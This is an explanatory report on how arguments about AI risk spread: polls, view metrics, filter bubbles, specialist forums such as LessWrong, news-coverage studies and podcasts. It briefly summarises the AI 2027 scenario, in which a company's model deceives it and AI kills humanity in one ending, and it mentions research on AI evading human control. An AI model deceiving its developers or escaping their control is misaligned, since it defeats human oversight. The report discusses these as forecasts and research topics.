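# How AI safety information and discourse reach different publics

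## What does it mean for an idea about AI risk to reach the public?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all the loss of human control over them. A fairly small number of specialists develop its arguments, often in papers, forums and newsletters that few outsiders read. Most other people encounter those arguments second-hand, if at all, through a newspaper story, a YouTube video, a paid advertisement or a remark from a friend. The arguments often reach them through a recommendation feed, where software chooses and orders posts for each user by predicting how that user will respond. For decades, communication researchers have studied how ideas reach the public, but mostly in advertising, health campaigns and party politics. Much of the vocabulary for describing how ideas about AI risk spread comes from that work.

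### The claim and its competitors

The main claim is that developers may build AI systems capable enough to escape human control, and that such systems could then do enormous damage. Specialists call the worst of these dangers existential risk, the risk that AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their future. People who accept that this risk is real disagree widely about its size. The main claim competes for attention with other worries about AI, such as lost jobs, deepfakes (AI-made images and recordings that imitate real people), biased decisions by automated systems, and the electricity, water and land that data centres use.

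One person can hold several of these worries and rank them. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, a report on an AP-NORC poll from the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. Theusch worries first about jobs, including his own, and pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. On loss of control, he mentions the film *Terminator* and says he can do nothing about it. He has heard of the idea, but it lacks salience for him, meaning importance compared with other issues.

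Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, with data from spring 2026, gives a rough national ranking. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), fear of AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fears of AI harming the environment, replacing human workers and damaging personal relationships all made the top 25. Marketplace doesn't list loss of control among the AI fears, though the survey may not have asked about it.

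### Many publics

A public is a group of people who get their information through similar channels and share an interest or situation. AI researchers read papers and argue on forums. Officials read briefings and hear from lobbyists and constituents. Employees of technology companies hear about AI risk from colleagues, and some own shares whose value depends on how the argument turns out. Viewers of science videos may come across it among clips on other topics. Partisan audiences encounter it as part of an existing political dispute. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China, and Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. An argument first made in English needs a translator or an interested local journalist to reach people outside the English-speaking world. A person can belong to several publics at once.

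Publics also differ in how much news they follow. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social science, divides British internet users into news lovers (about 22%), who use many sources regularly; daily briefers (55%), who use a few; and casual users (23%), who often go a day without news. About a quarter used no online news in a given week in 2021. If every serious newspaper carries a warning about AI, a news lover might therefore see it five times, while a casual user might not see it at all.

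The same words can mean different things to different people. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They note that an algorithmic feed can be an exciting feature to technologists and investors and a threat to mental health to parents and teachers. They study "frames", the shared schemes by which people interpret events, and treat them as circulating between specialist groups and the general public and changing as they do. They identify three main debates, including whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Explaining AI to colleagues, friends and family is one of the difficulties they say push professionals towards one frame or another. Because all the interviewees worked in AI, the study offers more evidence about how specialists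 talk than about how their relatives understood them.

### From a view to a letter

Saying that an idea "reached" someone can mean that the person was exposed to it (for example, a post appeared on their screen), paid attention to it, understood it, believed it, or acted on it. People who report on campaigns easily shift between these meanings, and have long done so. After the First World War, Krugman (1965) recalled, people commonly assumed that exposure equalled persuasion. By the 1960s, researchers had come to think the mass media had limited power.

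Exposure is the easiest step to count. It is usually measured in views, meaning displays or plays of a post or video, and platforms define these generously. On X (formerly Twitter), any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, including the post's author. X's *About view counts* gives the example of one person who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone, which counts as two views. X's developer documentation defines an "impression" as the post's appearance on a user's screen. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube has since 31 March 2025 counted a view each time the video starts to play or replay, with no minimum watching time. Instagram counts views of its Reels the same way, while TikTok has been less open about its method, according to Tubefilter, a trade publication about online video. Advertisers can also buy some of the total, because an advertisement in the Shorts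 feed adds a public view as soon as it starts playing, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*.

A million views does not mean a million people, and a platform can raise the number by changing how it counts views, even if the audience behaves exactly as before. YouTube bases creators' earnings on a separate count of "engaged views", from people who chose to keep watching, rather than on the public figure.

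Engaged views are one measure of attention. Others are the share of viewers who get a quarter or half of the way through a video, and viewer-minutes, the total time all viewers spend watching. A clip that everybody swipes past adds few viewer-minutes, but ten viewer-minutes could be one person watching for ten minutes or ten people watching for one. None of these measures shows whether viewers were doing something else at the same time. Likes and shares show that someone reacted, but people may share a video to mock it.

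Platform data do not show whether people understand or believe a claim, so researchers have to ask them. To test understanding, they can have people put the claim in their own words or pick it out from similar ones. Surveys are the usual measure of belief, but the answers can mislead when respondents understand the claim differently from specialists. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents expressed concern about a potential threat to human survival, yet the university's Brian O'Neill read the results as showing much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Actions such as letters to legislators, donations, votes and career changes can be counted, but a letter count does not separate people whom a campaign convinced from people who already agreed and only needed to know where to write.

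The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the losses. Suppose a creator, someone who makes videos for their own audience, publishes a short clip about losing control of AI and a long interview on the same subject.

| Step | What one would count | Short clip (invented) | Long interview (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Views | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Exposure | Different people behind those views | 800,000 | 80,000 |
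| Attention | People who watch most of it | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Understanding | People who can restate the claim | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Belief | People who think the claim true | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Action | People who write to a legislator | 200 | 300 |

The clip has ten times as many views as the interview but yields fewer letters, because the interview keeps a larger share of its audience at every step. The first row alone doesn't show this. The 20,000 believers aren't a measure of persuasion either. If 15,000 of them already held the view before watching, the clip changed 5,000 minds, and only a comparison with similar people who never saw it could show this.

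The pattern in such a table is familiar from campaign planning. The psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a series of stages, each of which loses part of the audience. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* (Huhman, Heitzler and Wong, 2004) used a version with three broad stages (attention, comprehension and acceptance) to keep expectations modest for a US government campaign to get children exercising. Experiments tend to hide the earliest loss because researchers usually put the message in front of participants, as the health study *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* observes. When twelve British pharmacies offered leaflets, people took only between 50% and 72% of them. Similarly, an experiment in which people grow more worried after reading an argument about existential risk from AI doesn't show how many would have read it unprompted.

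In practice, few campaigners measure the later stages in the table. *A Model of Social Media Effects in Public Health Communication Campaigns* (Kite, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 health campaigns on subjects such as smoking and vaccination. Sixty-eight reported figures such as views or reach, and 73 counted engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments. Only 30 measured knowledge, attitudes, beliefs or intentions, and 25 measured the outcome the campaign was for. In 55 of the 93, evaluators collected no data that could show whether the campaign met its objective. These were health campaigns, but anyone promoting a message about AI faces the same temptation to measure only views and likes, because platforms report them for free and a decent survey costs money.

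The staircase is a simplification. Kite and colleagues note that the evidence for its assumptions is thin, and that engagement can produce more exposure. The VERB planners expected some of the younger children to start exercising without ever forming an intention to. The researchers Robert Hornik and Itzhak Yanovitzky have argued that campaigns also work indirectly, through pressure in the news media or a change in policy. This is more important for a policy question such as AI, where a post that 3,000 people see can matter a good deal if one of them drafts legislation. The steps are best measured separately, because a given change in one doesn't produce a fixed change in another.

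### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

Exposure also depends on what else a person sees, and worry about narrow media diets predates recommendation feeds. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, gave an early statement of it in *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). He took from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT the idea of the "Daily Me", a package of news that each reader designs in advance. City newspapers show readers stories they would never have picked, such as ones about Germany or crime in Los Angeles, which the Daily Me would leave out. Sunstein argued that democracy needs both these unplanned encounters and a stock of common experience. He also warned of group polarisation, in which like-minded people who discuss a subject together tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view, partly because they hear mostly arguments on one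 side and partly because they want to look good to the group. The review *Disease and Cure?* notes that Sunstein's book on the subject already used the phrase "echo chamber".

Sunstein's examples of enclaves were political, but a forum full of people worried about AI, or of people who scoff at the worry, also fits his description. A reply to him in Boston Review defended enclaves. It accepted the remedy of more links between sites and argued that the big portals should also link to small community outlets, so that the wider public dialogue would benefit from them.

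In 2001 readers did their own filtering. Sunstein later remarked, in *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, that other people could now build your Daily Me for you by working out what "people like you" tend to like. The activist Eli Pariser centred a 2011 book on this and coined the term "filter bubble" for it. In the extract *Cause for Concern*, he describes prediction engines that create "a unique universe of information for each of us" and gives three ways this differs from choosing a partisan channel. You are alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. You cannot see the bubble, because the company does not tell you who it thinks you are. And you never chose to enter it. Pariser told The Marginalian, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that what people are likely to click on is not the same as what they need to know.

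A filter bubble forms when personalised software narrows what a person sees. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear views they already hold, whatever the cause. Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose content that suits their interests and opinions.

Suppose Maya is already anxious about AI, and her phone shows her almost nothing on the subject except predictions of catastrophe. She may have once lingered on a frightening clip, after which the software showed her more like it and, without her asking, stopped showing her posts about AI in medicine. That is a filter bubble. Or she may have subscribed to four channels that share her fears and skipped everything else. That is selective exposure, and a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts only, newest first) would show her much the same things. Or her closest friends may all belong to one campaign group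 and share the links in their group chat. In that case her social circle forms an echo chamber, with little help from software or from her seeking agreement. The first two cases are also echo chambers if she hears hardly any dissent, because the term describes the result, whatever the cause.

A list of the posts Maya saw would not show which story was true. The causes also reinforce one another. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who watches several anime clips. The system infers a taste for anime and recommends more, which produces more evidence of that taste, until travel and science fade from the feed. The paper's experiments used simulated shoppers and Amazon product data, but the example shows how the same feed can result from both the user's choices and the software's.

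The Reuters Institute's review sets a stricter test for an echo chamber. Following Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's 2008 book, it requires that the setting both amplify a message and shield it from rebuttal, which data from one platform can never establish. If Maya also watches evening news that interviews sceptics, she is not in an echo chamber, however one-sided the material on her phone is. Many studies in the review find that people like material they agree with but do not avoid material they disagree with. *Information Cocoons*, in the London Review of Books, raised early doubts about Sunstein's picture on similar grounds, seeing no reason why specialised media should end people's wish to know what most others know.

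Most studies in the Reuters Institute's review find that people who use search engines and social media see slightly more varied news, the opposite of what Pariser feared. Almost all of that research concerns news and party politics. On scientific subjects such as genetically modified food, stem cells and fracking, the American studies find a less clear preference for information people already agree with than in politics, and on some topics people seek out the opposing view. It is an open question whether people choose information about AI risk more as they do for politics or more as they do for these scientific subjects, and the answer may change if the parties take sides on it.

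## What do the specialist forums and newsletters do, and whom do they reach?

People who worry about AI risk do much of their arguing in specialist forums, newsletters and podcasts, which people already engaged with AI safety make mainly for one another. Three forums are central. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of halting advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community for improving human reasoning. According to the site's guide for new users, he also hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI. LessWrong's team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers working on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum belongs to a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, many of whom have concluded that the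 answer involves AI.

### Who may post, and which posts rise

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators read each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. They expect it to address arguments made in earlier posts, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. They publish rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their judgement. New users of the EA Forum can post straight away, though their first post doesn't appear on the front page immediately. Both sites automatically limit how often people with low scores or many recent downvotes can post.

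Moderators now spend much of their effort on text written by AI systems. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, reported in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that new content on the site had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the rules on AI writing. In March 2026 LessWrong announced that software would reject any post that scored too high on an AI-text detector, whether it came from a new or an established user. Authors can still include AI output in a labelled block. The moderators argue that readers want to know what a person believes, and that an author who pastes in a chatbot's confident sentence may not be able to defend it. In July the EA Forum (2026) took the milder step of automatically labelling posts by their detector score.

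Votes then decide how long a post stays in view. Each vote changes a post's score, or karma, and people who have earned more karma from their own writing can cast heavier votes. On the EA Forum the weight of a "strong vote" grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much weight as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. For years LessWrong ordered its front page with a formula from Hacker News, a technology discussion site, which a developer sets out in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

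score = karma / (age + b)^a

The developers choose the constants a and b. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that b is 2 hours and a is 1.5. A post with 100 karma that is 14 hours old scores 100/64, or about 1.6. A post with 20 karma that is 2 hours old scores 20/8, or 2.5, so it ranks higher. Posts with more karma stay near the top for longer, but all posts eventually move down the list.

Posts also move between the sites. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 question-and-answer page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the number of full members as 50 to 100. Whatever they publish there appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. A member who likes a LessWrong post can promote it to the Alignment Forum. Outsiders can also submit work to the Alignment Forum, which promises a decision within three days, and their posts are live on LessWrong in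 the meantime. Whether posts move between LessWrong and the EA Forum depends on their authors, who can link from one to the other.

### One front page for everyone, or one each

The formula above ranks posts the same way for everyone except users who have told the site to raise or lower certain topics, whereas a recommendation feed is personalized. It affects only people who visit the site, so a reader of LessWrong has usually chosen to be there or followed a link. On X or YouTube, software can show a post about AI to someone who has never looked for one.

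LessWrong has since moved partway towards a feed. Around the middle of 2024, its developers gave logged-in users a new default list, half latest posts and half personal recommendations from an outside company's software. In an early test, randomly chosen users who saw the recommendations clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group. When the developers investigated the increase, they found that the software was showing people the most clickbait-like posts. The software learned from clicks, votes and whether readers scrolled as far as the comments. Votes did little to correct the problem because they were rare and people seemed just as willing to vote on clickbait.

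The developers responded by requiring that half of the recommended posts be more than a year old, 30% between a month and a year old, and 20% newer than that. Clicks fell, but they kept the rule. One developer wrote that the work helped explain the state of the rest of the internet, "a slow decay from algorithms locally pursuing CTR" (click-through rate, the share of displayed links that people click). LessWrong is funded by donations, so the lost clicks cost it little, whereas a platform that sells advertising would lose revenue by making the same decision.

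### One step outward

Newsletters and podcasts carry this material to people who wouldn't read a forum thread. *Media channels* (2026), a directory for people who want to follow AI safety, lists dozens of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, a weekly summary of AI research. Transformer is a newsletter for decision-makers that mixes news with explainers and opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz frequently publishes detailed commentary on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel interviews influential thinkers about AI and its effects. The 80,000 Hours Podcast comes from a British nonprofit that helps people find careers working on what it considers the world's most pressing problems and that has focused mainly on AI since 2025.

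Forum posts can reach a wider audience through fairly automatic rules. The LessWrong podcast narrates every post that moderators have picked as especially good, plus any post that reaches 125 karma, so the forum's voters largely decide what the podcast's listeners hear.

Specialist forums also show their readers a good deal of what the press publishes about AI safety, along with other specialists' opinions of it. The posts under the EA Forum's *Public communication on AI safety* (2023) include links to Time, the Financial Times, The New York Times and The New Yorker. A link to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which called for a shutdown of advanced AI development, drew 211 points and 75 comments. A link to Patel's interview with the researcher Carl Shulman drew 110 points.

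### How large the audience is

The organisations that run the channels supply most of the available numbers, and each number counts something different.

| Channel | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Users during 2025 | about 4.2 million |
| LessWrong | Pages they opened during 2025 | about 22 million |
| LessWrong's email of selected posts | Subscribers, January 2025 | over 30,000 |
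| 80,000 Hours podcast | Subscribers on three platforms, 2025 | about 127,000 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | Hours of listening and watching, 2024 | about 375,000 |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter | Subscribers, end of 2024 | about 563,000 |

LessWrong's user count nearly doubled in 2025, according to Lightcone, and chatbots now send hundreds or thousands of people a day to the site. Web analytics, like view counts, can count the same person twice, and the average of about five pages per user suggests that many visitors look once and leave. The email list is probably a better guide to the number of regular readers, since over half of its subscribers typically open the emails.

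The 80,000 Hours podcast published 45 interviews in 2024 and ended the year with about 99,000 subscribers. Its total listening time that year was roughly four hours per subscriber. The audience grew quickly after the hosts began to release video, and YouTube's share of total listening time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. The organisation suspects that its YouTube viewers are less engaged than its other listeners.

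Advertising drove much of the newsletter's growth from about 179,000 subscribers in 2020. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in about two and a half years, then concluded in 2025 that they were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It cut back, and its *Half-year update* attributes slower growth in newsletter subscribers and fewer website visits to that decision.

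### How people enter the field

The best evidence on which readers went on to work on AI risk comes from two surveys of people who got involved, since audience counts do not show this. Neither survey covers AI safety alone.

The 2024 EA Survey of the effective altruism movement had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Respondents most often first heard of the movement from a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). LessWrong had been the leading answer in 2014, at 39.1%, but had since dropped to single digits. Women were more likely than men to have first heard of the movement from someone they knew (about 25% against 15%) and about half as likely to have heard of it through LessWrong (3.6% against 7.7%). 80,000 Hours also sent many people to the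 survey. Excluding them lowered its share of first contacts to 11.5% but hardly changed its rank among the leading sources.

The other survey covered people closer to the field. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited people whose work on global catastrophic risks it thought especially promising, and about 350 replied. They picked the organisations, events and writers that had mattered most to them from a long list. In the rounded counts that Lightcone published, 80,000 Hours came up about 125 times, university groups 90, effective altruism conferences 70, Yudkowsky's writing 45 and the rest of LessWrong 40.

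These answers suggest that reading usually works alongside meeting people, such as at a university group or a conference. They describe only those who stayed, so someone who read LessWrong for a month, found it unconvincing or unfriendly and left would appear in neither survey. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about its survey, whose respondents were selected for having had good experiences.

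### From a scenario to a mass audience

AI 2027 is the clearest case of a specialist text reaching millions of people. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped write it. It forecasts the next few years as a story. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, the systems improve faster than anyone can check them, and the company discovers that its best model is deceiving it. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills humanity. In the other, the developers slow down in time and a small group of people keeps control.

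The scenario AI 2027 first appeared on its own website, which Lightcone designed, and this helped it spread through several channels at once. On LessWrong it set off a long discussion of timelines, the field's word for estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project explained the modelling behind it in a blog. Hundreds of news stories followed in more than a dozen languages. Video makers also retold the story, including 80,000 Hours, whose 34-minute film drew millions of views. Lightcone reports that the US vice president and many federal officials read the scenario.

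About 5 million users visited the AI 2027 site in 2025, more than visited LessWrong, but they opened only about two pages each. Lightcone's best estimate is that around 100 million people read or watched something about the scenario, but this figure is much less certain. The two most popular videos have about 13 million views between them, so nearly all the rest would have to come from news stories, smaller videos and social media posts, whose audiences overlap and are hard to count. The estimate also appeared in an appeal for donations.

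Some of the specialists who supported the text disagreed with it. In its appeal, for instance, Lightcone calls the timelines too short but still defends the project, arguing that a concrete story helps people think about the future. Forum readers could follow that dispute in detail, but someone who watched a video of the story might well learn the date and the ending but little about how uncertain both were.

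Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took a more traditional route with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Lightcone, which worked on its marketing, considers it a more faithful statement of the case than AI 2027, though less prominent.

### Persuading elites first

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in 2026 that rich technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years to persuade elite institutions that existential risk was a serious matter. The argument for this approach was that a few companies build the most advanced systems and a few officials would write the rules for them, so persuading a few people in the right jobs might matter more than winning over a million voters. In its appeal, Lightcone judges LessWrong by the same standard,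 counting the site's traffic as worthless unless it reaches people with influence and improves their decisions.

According to the Inquirer, the strategy created a pipeline of staff who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. 80,000 Hours runs part of that pipeline. Its job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year, in AI safety and other areas, and the organization knows of 142 people who found positions through the board in 2024. It also draws up lists of candidates for hiring managers.

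Influence on ideas is harder to establish. Lightcone asserts that LessWrong has heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five big AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, recalled that a Beijing research institute described the risks of AI using much the same categories as a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He did not know how much one had influenced the other, and pointed to years of unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western experts.

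Some advocates now think the specialist forums and newsletters left most people out. Andrea Miotti, who founded the British campaign group ControlAI, speaks of a "massive awareness gap" with the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Passing laws usually requires voters who care, or at least legislators who expect them to. Kokotajlo also told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be too "cozy" with the developers to propose anything that would hurt them.

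People had tried to reach the public before. Yudkowsky's Time article and street protests by the campaign group PauseAI both date from 2023, and people on the EA Forum were already arguing in 2022 over whether to stop telling the public that AI risk is unlike *Terminator*. The change seems to be in where donors and organisations put money and staff.

### A closed circle?

A fair amount of evidence supports the criticism that a long effort to reach insiders can leave a field's members talking mostly to each other. LessWrong's moderators expect newcomers to know concepts from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The original version has about 700 posts, though a selection of 50 serves as an introduction. Established users' votes count for more, so the people who judge a new idea are largely those whose own ideas the community already liked. A small group can also write a large share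 of the posts. In November 2025, 41 writers on a residential programme at Lightcone's Berkeley campus produced nearly 30% of LessWrong's posts and 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring ones.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers complained about a membership refusal by the AI Alignment Forum after a long and opaque process. An administrator replied that the forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Members can promote other people's work, so the administrators want people they trust, and they can more easily trust someone they already know.

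The circle of funders is also small. Lightcone's main institutional donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About half of the fund's grant advisers have had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone, which says it is friends with many of the people who tend to get the role. Lightcone also helped build the software the fund uses to allocate its money. Recusal is the proper safeguard, but a field that needs it this often has few independent judges. Open Philanthropy's survey has a milder version of this problem, because the funder chose whom to ask and then used the answers in its funding decisions.

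Defenders reply that a small expert audience makes serious discussion possible. The Alignment Forum's administrators compare a suitable post to something a researcher would raise at a workshop, where nobody has to explain the basics. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so an unpopular argument can still rank highly. There are signs that this works. On the EA Forum, a post on why some people rejected a well-known 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI received 144 points. The complaint about the Alignment Forum appeared on LessWrong, and the administrator answered it there.

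The reply is convincing about disagreement among people who share the background, but less so about people who think the whole approach is mistaken. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. An expert of that opinion has little reason to read 50 essays on rationality before submitting a first comment, and one who tried would have to start from arguments the community wrote. Open debate on the forums is therefore weak evidence that their conclusions would withstand outside criticism.

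Advocates have found jargon the easiest part of this to change. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and set up Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might evade human control. In 2026 he told a gathering of online creators in Berkeley that it had taken him some time to learn how to talk about extinction outside AI safety circles. People outside those circles do not use terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems) or "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems with goals of their own, which may differ from the intended ones), and he said the words "don't mean anything to them."

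Ladish practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He would introduce himself as an AI researcher and tell them, "I think we might all die", and by his account they usually wanted to hear more. He would remember the strangers who wanted to talk more readily than those who didn't, so the method may work less well than he thinks. His sentence also leaves out the reason for the fear, which the term "mesa-optimizers" at least points to. A stranger who asks why still needs some version of the idea that training can produce a system with the wrong goals.

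## What do news outlets and social platforms say about AI risk?

Researchers use content analysis to study what journalists, podcasters and social media users say about AI risk. They collect a large set of articles or posts (a corpus), sort the items by subject or tone, and count them. Early studies of AI coverage relied on keyword lists and human readers. In many recent studies, a language model sorts the items and people check a sample.

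### Newspapers before and after ChatGPT

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times, tracking keywords and how positive or negative the language was. As Anthis and colleagues describe the results, worry about losing control of AI was growing, alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. This worry therefore appeared in the newspaper well before chatbots became popular, though the coverage was favourable on the whole.

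That favourable tone was typical. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports that most studies found positive coverage, with a slight drift towards the negative. Stories about business, healthcare and education tended to be upbeat, while negative ones dealt with bias, job losses, loss of control and war. However, the New York Times was the main source in six of the most thorough studies, so conclusions about "the media" often rested heavily on one paywalled newspaper. A few people also supplied much of the content. In one study of American and British coverage, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space. In another, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles.

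Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular, free-to-read English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles were published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Software then labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels.

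Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to around 30%, and phrases like "AI risks" appeared more often without explanation. A reader could therefore have seen many warnings in early 2023 without learning that some concerned loss of control. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the growth in volume is less certain than the change in wording.

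Anthis and colleagues compared 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 with about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to cluster words that appeared in similar contexts. On Twitter, the cluster they labelled "existential risk" included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper cluster, "x-risk campaigns", included "campaign to stop", "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The newspaper terms seem to reflect reporting on campaigns against killer robots at least as much as the argument that AI developers could lose control of their systems.

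The researchers also warn that an argument for caution can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. Investors may hear that superintelligence is coming, but not that it therefore needs strict regulation, and so want to fund it. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited Yudkowsky, an advocate of stopping AI development, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. The mechanism is plausible, but the study supports it with one striking case and did not measure how often it happens.

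### How much of the bad news is about extinction?

Several scholars have sorted the public argument about AI into a few competing narratives. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors proposed four in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), the existential risk narrative is about the danger of systems beyond human control, and the "effective accelerationist" narrative is that the benefits of rapid development outweigh minimal risks. A third is about present dangers such as deepfakes, and the fourth is an attempt to balance the different risks. The Hertie School, where one of the co-authors works, adds that the narratives may serve commercial or political interests and may push less publicised concerns off the agenda. *The Stories We Govern By* draws a similar division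 from manifestos, into existential risk, acceleration and present harms.

These schemes help readers recognise an argument, but manifestos state positions more purely than news stories do, and a list of narratives doesn't show how often readers meet each one. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It uses 42,853 English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into types, so an article could count under more than one type.

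| Type of risk | Examples in the coverage | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to self-image | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
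| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining damage | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is one in 14 of the articles about harm but a little under 3% of all the AI articles collected. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa.

The totals are approximate. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 harms with their own and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. The corpus ends before AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the recent disputes over data centres, so the existential and environmental shares may both be considerably higher today.

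### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

In the 27-country corpus, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles about harm and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The same three researchers looked more closely at the United States in a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which includes 7,893 American articles from 69 outlets. They took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

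When left-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they meant unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT whose guardrails break easily. Right-leaning outlets meant AI that could annihilate humankind or end human control over civilisation. On misuse, some right-leaning outlets feared that the government would make AI "woke", while some left-leaning ones feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. The researchers found politicised language in the coverage of misuse but not in the coverage of safety.

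Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and the contrast on safety is based on examples rather than a count. The contrast still bears on whether AI risk will become a party issue. The researchers cite a theory that an issue becomes politicised when positions on it diverge, coverage is intense and the public considers it relevant. Coverage was plentiful by 2024, but a gap of about two percentage points in how often outlets mentioned extinction is a small divergence.

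### Interviews, short videos and discussion boards

Existential risk gets more room in long interviews than in news stories. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a popular interview show. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They also found 120 conclusions about jobs and 98 about human relationships, and on both subjects optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones. One guest can account for several conclusions, so these figures do not show how many guests held each view.

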